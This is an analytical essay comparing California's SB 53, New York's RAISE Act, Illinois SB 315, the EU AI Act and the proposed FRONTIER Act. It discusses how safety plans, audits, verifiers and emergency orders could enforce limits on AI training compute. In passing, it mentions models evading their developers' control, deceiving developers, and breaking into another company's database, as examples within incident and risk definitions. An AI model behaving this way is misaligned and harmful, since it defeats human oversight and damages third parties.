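A compute regulator would also need to change the order of the steps and collect regular usage figures from the first day, before it reviewed any plan. In California, most farmers have to report their pumping to the state only after their local plan has failed, so the board began collecting these figures six years after the first plans were due. That delay was damaging but perhaps tolerable, because the basin changes slowly. If a compute regulator started measuring only after it had found a plan inadequate, the training run it was meant to prevent could already be over.

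## Frontier AI laws and bills that require safety plans

By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write safety plans, and the European Union had similar requirements in force. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal version. All five require plans for catastrophic risks, but none requires a developer to plan how it will stay within a compute limit. Compute only helps determine which developers must write a plan. These measures are still the closest to a layered regime for AI, and they differ most in what the government can do about a poor plan.

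### Five instruments compared

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers explain how they will assess and manage such risks in a document called a frontier AI framework.

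| Instrument | What must the developer plan? | By when? | Who reviews the plan? | Who checks conduct? | What can the state do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 | Nobody | The Attorney General, if there is reason to sue | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 | Nobody, but a new office can write rules | The new office and the Attorney General | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
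| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | 1 January 2028 | Nobody | An independent auditor, every year | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | How it manages systemic risk | Before release | The AI Office, without formal approval | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Demand information and changes, restrict sales, fine up to 3% of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | How it manages catastrophic risk | One year after enactment | A licensed verifier, for the very largest developers | An annual auditor, and the verifier | Seek fines of up to $1 million a day, suspend a model in an emergency |

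### California and New York: plans without approval

SB 53 was the model for the other two state laws. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, according to the text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The topics include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

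No public body approves the framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so leaving out one of the ten topics would probably be unlawful. But a developer could cover the topic of outside testing by writing that it asks outsiders to test its models "where appropriate", and a court would have little basis for calling that too weak.

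SB 53 therefore addresses developers that have no plan or ignore the one they have, but it does little about inadequate plans. It also makes an ambitious plan riskier than a vague one. A developer that promises to test every model for 60 days breaks the law if it stops after 50, while one that promises "rigorous testing" can stop whenever it likes. Customers and journalists may put some pressure on companies to promise more, since the frameworks are public.

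A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It does not need anyone's consent, and the old version does not stay in force pending review. A developer about to miss its own safety target could therefore lower the target first and lawfully follow the weaker framework. It would have to explain the change publicly, which may discourage some companies.

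The state receives only limited information about developers' conduct. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's database, its developer might not have to report the break-in unless it hurt someone, caused catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

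Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late could leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step but argue that California still needs fuller reports of serious incidents and better ways to evaluate models, and should prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

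The argument is reasonable for a law meant to learn about risks, but it is less convincing about verification. SB 53 does not require an audit or give any office a right to inspect a developer's systems. It protects employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, but its own protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

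New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and large developers must register with the state every two years. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53.

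The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which will have broad power to write rules and enforce the Act. The state's Attorney General will also enforce certain duties, according to Davis Polk. The office could use its rules to make frameworks more specific, for example by requiring developers to say how often they test a model and who does the testing. A sufficiently precise rule would have a similar effect to a power to approve or reject each plan, because a vague framework would violate it. Much will depend on how broadly the office interprets its power.

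### Illinois: audits that test compliance

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' documents about themselves to verification by outsiders. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and, each year, hire an auditor.

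The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. This reduces the danger that Coglianese and Lazer saw in letting companies choose and pay their auditors, though an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

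The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, including the requirement that it follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. It does not have to judge whether the framework would keep risks low.

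Suppose a framework requires one test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer's own staff run it the week before release. If the auditor confirms that the test took place, the developer has complied, even if the auditor thinks a single late test is useless. This kind of audit could have passed the American meat plants with incomplete hazard analyses, as long as they followed their deficient plans.

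A bad audit result has no direct legal consequence. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. The Attorney General could then sue over the failures the report describes, but would still have to prove them. If the developer removes the most revealing passages as trade secrets, the state may know less than the auditor.

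Illinois sets one condition on developing frontier models. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns in less than a second. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. It does not include the safety framework, though a legislature could require one in the same filing.

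### The European Union: duties about results as well as plans

The AI Act requires a company that has notified the Commission of a model above the EU's threshold to reduce the model's systemic risks, so following its own plan is not a sufficient defense. The Commission can object to a plan that leaves a serious risk unmitigated, as well as to any departure from the plan.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. By the time they release each new model, they also send the office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means. The code therefore works much like the guides that accompany American food rules. Meta refused to sign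 in 2025.

A company can release a model without the AI Office's formal approval of its framework. If the office has doubts, for example because the framework doesn't explain convincingly how the company would stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, the Commission can first demand documents and test results. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give the evaluators access. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request specific safeguards. The company can offer commitments in discussions with the Commission, which can make them binding.

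If safeguards are not enough, the Commission can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, withholds information, gives false information or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which for the hypothetical developer is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. That is 1,200 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

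Cooley groups the EU with California and New York as regimes that mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks. That describes much of what companies must do, but it omits the Commission's powers to test a model and order changes. Those powers make the EU's regime the most complete of those already in force. Its weakness is that its harshest measures only restrict access to the European market. A company could withdraw a model from Europe, keep training it in California and use it for its own research. The company would lose European customers, but the EU has no explicit power to stop the training.

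### The FRONTIER Act: verifiers who judge adequacy

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

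The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers above the compute threshold into three tiers. All must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must also publish a framework, hire an auditor each year, and register with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must meet all these requirements and also hire a licensed verifier.

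These tests would cover some companies that the state laws largely exempt. A laboratory with $20 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years would count as large under the bill but fall far below the states' revenue threshold. However, a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion, because a developer has to meet both tests. It would have to report incidents but not write a framework.

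The annual audit is similar to the one in Illinois. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The verifier has the more demanding job of judging whether the framework, the developer's governance and its safeguards are adequate. It must identify weaknesses and recommend corrections in its reports. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding. It also assesses models that the developer uses only internally.

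Under the bill, the government reviews the plans of verifiers, who in turn review the developers' plans. An organisation that wants to be a verifier must submit a plan that includes its testing methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of that plan adequate before granting a licence. This needs fewer government experts than reviewing each developer's framework directly, but the Under Secretary's staff would still have to know enough to recognise a poor testing method.

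Under an unusual standard of adequacy, a developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $500 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, since the expected damage is $100 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, since the expected damage is then $1 trillion. The threshold is 5%. Assessors may disagree widely about this chance, so the choice of verifier might decide the outcome. The standard would also allow this model a 4% chance of catastrophe, which would shock people in most industries.

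Verification would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months later. Even if the government licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules, the first report might arrive two years after the bill became law. At the growth rate used earlier, the largest training runs would use sixteen times as much compute by then.

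### Between a bad report and an emergency

When a verifier finds a weakness, the bill gives the developer 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary.

But no provision of the bill plainly requires a developer to correct the problems a verifier finds. Suppose the verifier finds that thieves could easily steal the model's weights, the developer replies that it will improve security next year, and the verifier calls this inadequate. Once the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary on time, it has met every deadline. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to see whether the developer has made the corrections, and the public can read a redacted report. The developer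 could be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, but not simply because the framework promised too little.

Regulations might close this gap. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules could require developers to correct their frameworks, although the mention of licences suggests that the sponsors may have had verifiers in mind. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), frameworks would have to meet these requirements, but the section of the bill that requires developers to write a framework doesn't mention them. A court would probably read the two sections together, but it would be safer for Congress to add a sentence connecting them.

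Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for setting one public standard and licensing competing verifiers, but criticised it for lacking earlier, milder powers. The case of the stolen weights supports that criticism. The government could only demand another report or, if the danger became imminent, suspend the model. It would have no intermediate power, such as bank regulators' power to stop Wells Fargo from expanding. If the government could order a developer to make the verifier's corrections, or forbid it to add chips until it had made them, it could act while the problem was still small.

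The sponsors may change other parts too, since Trahan's late-2026 rewrite would reportedly add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The July text already requires verifiers to consider the risks of internal use. If the new audits applied to every large developer, they would cover companies too small to need a verifier.

### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the five that would explicitly let a government stop a model's development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk that is present or impending. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

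The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this step if there is no time. The developer has 10 days after the order is issued to request a hearing, where the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

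Only the federal trial court in Washington could hear challenges to the order, apart from constitutional claims, and filing a challenge would not automatically suspend the order. This would avoid much of the delay that weakened the backstops for air pollution and groundwater. Developers would have some protection from a hostile administration, because the Secretary would have to lift the order once its stated conditions were met and Congress would have to receive a copy of it within three days. However, developers could not normally challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it.

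Under the bill, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any new model that the developer trains largely on the original's outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A company therefore could not escape a suspension by distilling the original model into a smaller one.

Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. The fine alone might not deter the hypothetical developer, which spends about $20 million a day on compute for training and research, because an order that left more than half of that compute idle could cost it more than the fine. But a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and a person who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison would presumably deter executives more than a daily fine.

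### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce these measures. By the end of 2026, California's law had applied only since January, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers only since August. New York's law had not taken effect, the main duties in Illinois were more than a year away, and the federal bill had not passed.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the group believed OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

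The accusation shows how a law based on developers' own promises can lead to arguments about their wording. A company that writes an unclear promise benefits from the ambiguity and can rewrite the promise afterwards. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could have asked OpenAI to clarify the sentence before anyone relied on it.

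In November, important choices about how to run the law were still open. Ziosi and colleagues discuss which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may show how often something went wrong but not which company's plan failed.

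The European Commission would normally ask a company for information before evaluating a model or requesting changes, and these requests can stay confidential. The lack of a public fine in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission was not using its powers.

### What the laws do about compute

The American laws and the FRONTIER Act don't list training compute among the facts that developers must publish. SB 53's transparency reports, for example, cover a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered. This may eventually lead to records like those the EU already requires.

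A developer could voluntarily put a compute limit in its framework, and SB 53 would then make the limit weakly binding. Suppose the hypothetical developer promised to use no more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year for training and research. Keeping the promise would leave compute worth about $5 billion a year unused, while breaking it could lead to a fine of $1 million. The developer could avoid even that fine by deleting the promise first and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

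The FRONTIER Act would make such a promise somewhat stronger. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, still far less than $5 billion, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to follow its framework. However, the developer could still amend the framework to remove the limit. A verifier might object, but only if the removal made the safeguards inadequate.

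The Under Secretary probably could not impose a compute limit by regulation. The bill allows minimum requirements for frameworks, which might include a duty to keep compute records if that helped to manage catastrophic risk. A numerical cap would be much harder to justify, particularly because Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The Secretary could use the emergency power to restrict the training of a particular model, but only for as long as the Secretary could show that a catastrophe was imminent. A cap that applied every year to every large developer would need a new law.

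## Several authorities over the same developers

A company that trains AI models in California and sells them in New York, Illinois and Europe will soon answer to at least four governments. The FRONTIER Act would add a federal official and, for the largest companies, a private verifier. Whether these authorities could hold developers to one compute limit depends on who sets the total, who divides it up, and whose rules prevail in a conflict.

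### Polycentric governance and fragmentation

In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two co-authors described American metropolitan areas, with their many overlapping local governments, as "polycentric". They argued that such an area could work as a system if its governments took account of one another, by competing, making contracts or cooperating, and had some way to settle conflicts, such as a court. Polycentric governance is government by several independent authorities that meet these conditions, which distinguish it from mere fragmentation.

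Suppose California and New York each allowed developers 100 units of research compute a year and counted only the chips inside their borders. Developers could use 200 units without breaking either law. In a polycentric arrangement, the two states would agree on a joint total, exchange records so that each unit counted once, and take disputes to a court both accepted. They could still keep separate inspectors.

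The FRONTIER Act contains a small example of such coordination, which lets federal and state governments enforce the same rule without making a developer defend against both at once. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a state attorney general can opt in to receive developers' reports and can sue a developer that breaks the bill's rules, normally after notifying the federal Attorney General. If the federal government is already suing over the same violation, the state has to wait. If the federal case ends without settling the matter, a state case already under way can resume.

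Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a winner of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people share fisheries, pastures and water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from communities that had managed such resources for a long time. Three are directly relevant to compute: users, or people accountable to them, monitor what everyone takes; sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness of the breach; and large systems nest small organisations inside bigger ones.

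Monitoring was often easy in the cases Elinor Ostrom studied. A farmer waiting for his turn at an irrigation channel can see whether his neighbour has closed the gate, but an AI developer can't see what runs on a rival's chips. Groundwater users in the West Basin near Los Angeles, which Ostrom studied for her doctorate, had a similar problem and relied on a neutral "watermaster" who reported everyone's pumping each year. AI developers could accept having their yearly compute totals published in FLOP, since these reveal far less than their code.

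Graduated sanctions carry over less well to compute limits. In a village, a small fine is mainly a warning, because neighbours care about their reputation and will notice a second offence. Starting with a small penalty would be too slow against a large unauthorised training run, and the enforcement pyramid has the same problem.

Nesting, in which lower authorities operate under higher ones, carries over best to AI. Belfield proposes national regulators under an International AI Agency, backed by an agreement that would stop countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Regulators could likewise withhold chips from companies that refused oversight. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The concentration of the AI supply chain would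 give the higher levels real power over the lower ones, but only as long as training powerful models requires large numbers of scarce chips.

Overuse eventually hurt Ostrom's communities, like California's groundwater users, so they also had a reason for restraint that AI developers largely lack. Four developers could negotiate more easily than 400 farmers, but they might agree on a lenient limit or one that kept newcomers out. American antitrust law also generally forbids competitors to agree among themselves to restrict output. The developers could help design the measurements, but a government would have to set the total.

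### Acceptable plans with an unacceptable total

A regulator that reviews plans one at a time cannot enforce a shared total. Suppose the national limit is 100 units of research compute a year, and four developers used 40 units each last year. Each now files a plan for 30. Every plan cuts that developer's research compute by a quarter, but the four plans together exceed the limit by 20 units.

As in California's groundwater basins, the law would have to require that the plans together stay within the limit, and one office would have to see them all. The law would also need a way to remove the extra 20 units. Scaling down every request by the same proportion would give each developer 25 units, but it would reward exaggeration. If one developer had asked for 60 units and the others for 30 each, the requests would total 150. The developer that exaggerated would receive 40 units and the others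 20 each. Shares should therefore depend on something a developer cannot choose when it writes its plan.

The choice matters more when developers differ in size. In the table, four developers together used 160 units last year and have to share 100.

| Developer | Last year's use | Equal shares | Shares by past use | Equal shares after D sells 15 units to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 25 | 50 | 40 |
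| B | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 18.75 | 25 |
| D | 10 | 25 | 6.25 | 10 |

Equal shares favour small developers. D could more than double its research, while A would lose more than two-thirds. Equal shares also reward companies for splitting up. If A became two companies, there would be five shares of 20, and A's owners would hold 40 units instead of 25. This is another reason to apply a limit to whole corporate groups.

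Allocating shares by past use favours the developer that used the most compute in the base year, which may be the one that raced hardest. Every developer cuts its use by the same 37.5%, so the largest keeps its lead, and a newcomer gets nothing unless the regulator holds some units back. The base year must also be over before the government announces it, or developers would increase their use to earn larger shares.

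Tradable permits can start from either division. Suppose an extra unit of compute is worth $90 million to A and $40 million to D. If D sells A a permit for one unit at $65 million, both gain $25 million. Trading moves compute to the developers that can pay the most for it, and anyone who receives permits for free can profit by selling them. If the government auctions the permits instead, the public gets the money, but a newcomer has to pay for every unit, including its first.

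Trading works well for a pollutant like carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same harm whichever factory emits it. The same may not be true of compute. If A bought all 100 units, the total would stay the same, but A could train a model with four times the compute available to each of four developers with equal shares. A regulator that allowed trading would therefore need a separate cap on the units that one company could hold or use in a single run.

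### State limits and federal pre-emption

Congress has not yet passed a law that stops states from limiting compute, but several proposals would restrict what states can do. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes how President Trump called for a single federal standard instead of 50 state regimes in November 2025 and issued an executive order towards that goal a month later. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. Jung argues that pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, will take a bipartisan compromise.

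Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. It defined development to include training, so it would almost certainly have blocked a state compute cap. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would also have applied to a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

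The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a narrower clause that stops states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets.

A numerical compute limit is not on this list, so a state could argue that it may still set one. But it would struggle to check or enforce the limit. If it justified the limit by catastrophic risk, the clause could stop it from demanding compute records, requiring an outside audit of the total, or making developers get a plan approved before training. The state could still pass general laws that do not target AI developers, such as a cap on the electricity any large data centre may draw. Such a cap would restrict compute indirectly,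 though it would not distinguish research from work for customers.

The clause also covers more developers than the federal rules that would replace the state ones. The bill's duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, but its pre-emption covers anyone who builds an AI model. If better algorithms let a small company train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have no duties under the bill, and states could not impose their own in the three areas. The Under Secretary could not close this gap, because the bill allows the office to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it.

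Trahan is reportedly rewriting the clause so that it pre-empts only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. If the federal law had no compute limit, a state could then set its own and require the records and audits needed to enforce it. Such a rule is easy to apply to numbers, since a state deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents is clearly less strict than a federal deadline of 72 hours. A state law that requires a yearly audit of every developer is harder to compare with a federal law that requires closer scrutiny of only the largest, and courts would have to decide which was stricter.

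Companies object that the strictest state could end up setting policy for the whole country. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives another reason to rely on the federal government, which has far more money, staff and experience with complicated rules than any state. But he notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Strong state laws would be a valuable backup if the federal regulator did little. Bullock would accept pre-emption that replaced state audits, disclosures and incident reports with robust federal versions, but he thought the June draft displaced so much else that it would do more harm than good.

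Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November. Axios predicted in June that Democrats would probably replace the bipartisan deal with their own framework if they won the House. They won, so the narrower form of pre-emption now has better prospects, although Trump could veto it.

### Whether existing federal powers are enough

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A commenter replied that no statute allows this and that the two most likely candidates, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), would probably fail in court.

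IEEPA, a 1977 law, gives the president broad economic powers in a declared emergency. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that these powers do not include imposing tariffs. They shared the fairly narrow reasoning that IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. A progressive tax on research compute would therefore almost certainly fail under IEEPA, and an auction of permits might fail too, because it would raise revenue.

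A cap is different because the statute explicitly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" certain dealings. But the emergency must come mainly from outside the United States, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could point to foreign governments that steal American models, or to foreign investors in the AI companies, but neither argument would easily justify limiting how much research an American company does on its own chips.

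Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. He saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, and he counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them before. This reasoning would weigh against a compute cap. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, though the comment treats it as the view of the whole Court. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, and the other three justices dissented. The votes in the tariff case are therefore a poor guide to how the Court would rule on a compute cap.

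The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Congress designed its main powers to compel companies with steel mills and tank factories in mind. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to make developers report on their training. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

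Both were demands for more of something, and the comment argues that courts would distrust an attempt to use the same Act to make data centres produce less. That objection is strong but not decisive. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and the Commerce Department's rules under it provide for orders that set a maximum quantity for a particular use. A president could try to write a compute cap as one of these orders, but would still have to show that it promoted national defence, and would have no precedent for using the Act to slow a technology down. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any later use would need another extension.

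On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls against frontier AI models. Bullock explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public altogether. But the order only restricted who could use a finished model, so Anthropic could have lawfully used the same compute to train another one.

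These powers might support a reporting duty or a brief emergency stop, but they are a poor basis for a limit that has to last for years and divide a total amount of compute among rival developers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from Bullock's institute, finds the Defense Production Act and export rules promising for parts of an oversight regime but concludes that a robust one would almost certainly need new legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of limits on AI research, also argues that the authority must come from Congress. It warns that an approval requirement may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair hearing.

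The FRONTIER Act would narrow these options further by making its own emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce an order that used another statute for that purpose. The Act would not block a compute limit aimed at slower or less certain dangers, but the president would still need a statute that allowed it.

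### Private verifiers or government reviewers

Licensed verifiers would be another authority, with access to a company's records but no power to give it orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its verifier from those that Commerce had licensed. Supporters want several verifiers to compete. Fathom argues that testing methods would improve faster through competition than if Congress fixed them in law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that specialists in the industry have more expertise and capacity than the government, which could limit itself to licensing them and acting on imminent risks.

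Competition could also make verifiers lenient. Bullock warns that the Illinois law could start a race to the bottom, with auditors winning business by causing their clients the least trouble. A verifier with four clients of equal size would risk a quarter of its income by rejecting one developer's safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this through licensing. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Later, they would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

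The bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier at all. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the shield removes most of the threat of liability, which Bullock considers the main deterrent to rubber-stamp audits in Illinois. Deterrence would then depend mostly on the Under Secretary being willing to revoke licences, which would be hard if only two or three verifiers existed and their clients had nowhere else to go.

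Verifiers could be in short supply from the start. Once Commerce had licensed one verifier with room for even one client, the deadline for hiring a verifier would begin to run for every existing very large developer. amuse on X (2026), a conservative newsletter, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage works like a ban. A nine-month queue would also make it impossible to deliver the six-monthly assessments that the bill requires. The bill orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market each year, but the newsletter objects that the reports could come after a few firms had already taken control. It proposes published waiting times, written reasons for rejections, and a right for developers to take valid evidence from one verifier to another.

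Two California bills dealt with other parts of this market. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, if a licensed private body had certified a model, its developer would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. On its July wording, the FRONTIER Act might leave both approaches alone because it pre-empts only obligations on developers, while SB 813's certification was voluntary and AB 1405 mainly placed duties on auditors.

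Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. He has said third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X, which draws on reporting by the Washington Examiner. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for their income. But the government would need the same scarce experts, whom AI companies can pay much more, and an administration could abuse the reviews for political ends.

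A compute limit could combine the two approaches. Counting a developer's FLOP takes access and patience more than judgement about acceptable risk, so a licensed verifier could do it, especially if the government assigned verifiers at random and paid them from a fee on all developers. A public authority should divide the total among developers, because compute allotted to one is unavailable to the others, and a verifier that works for one developer sees only that developer's plan.

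## A compute limit run through plans and a backstop, step by step

This section uses an invented regime, which no legislature has proposed, to show how plans, review and a backstop would work together to enforce a compute limit. The limit resembles an idea in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which is to cap the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from about two-thirds to about a fifth.

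### The rules and their dates

The statute lets each covered developer use at most 20% of its compute for capabilities research. Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more powerful, even if it also makes them safer, because developers could otherwise label most of their research as safety work. Idle chips do not count toward the total, so a developer can't raise its allowance by buying old chips and switching them off. Congress sets the percentage, and each developer's plan explains how it will measure its use and stay within the cap.

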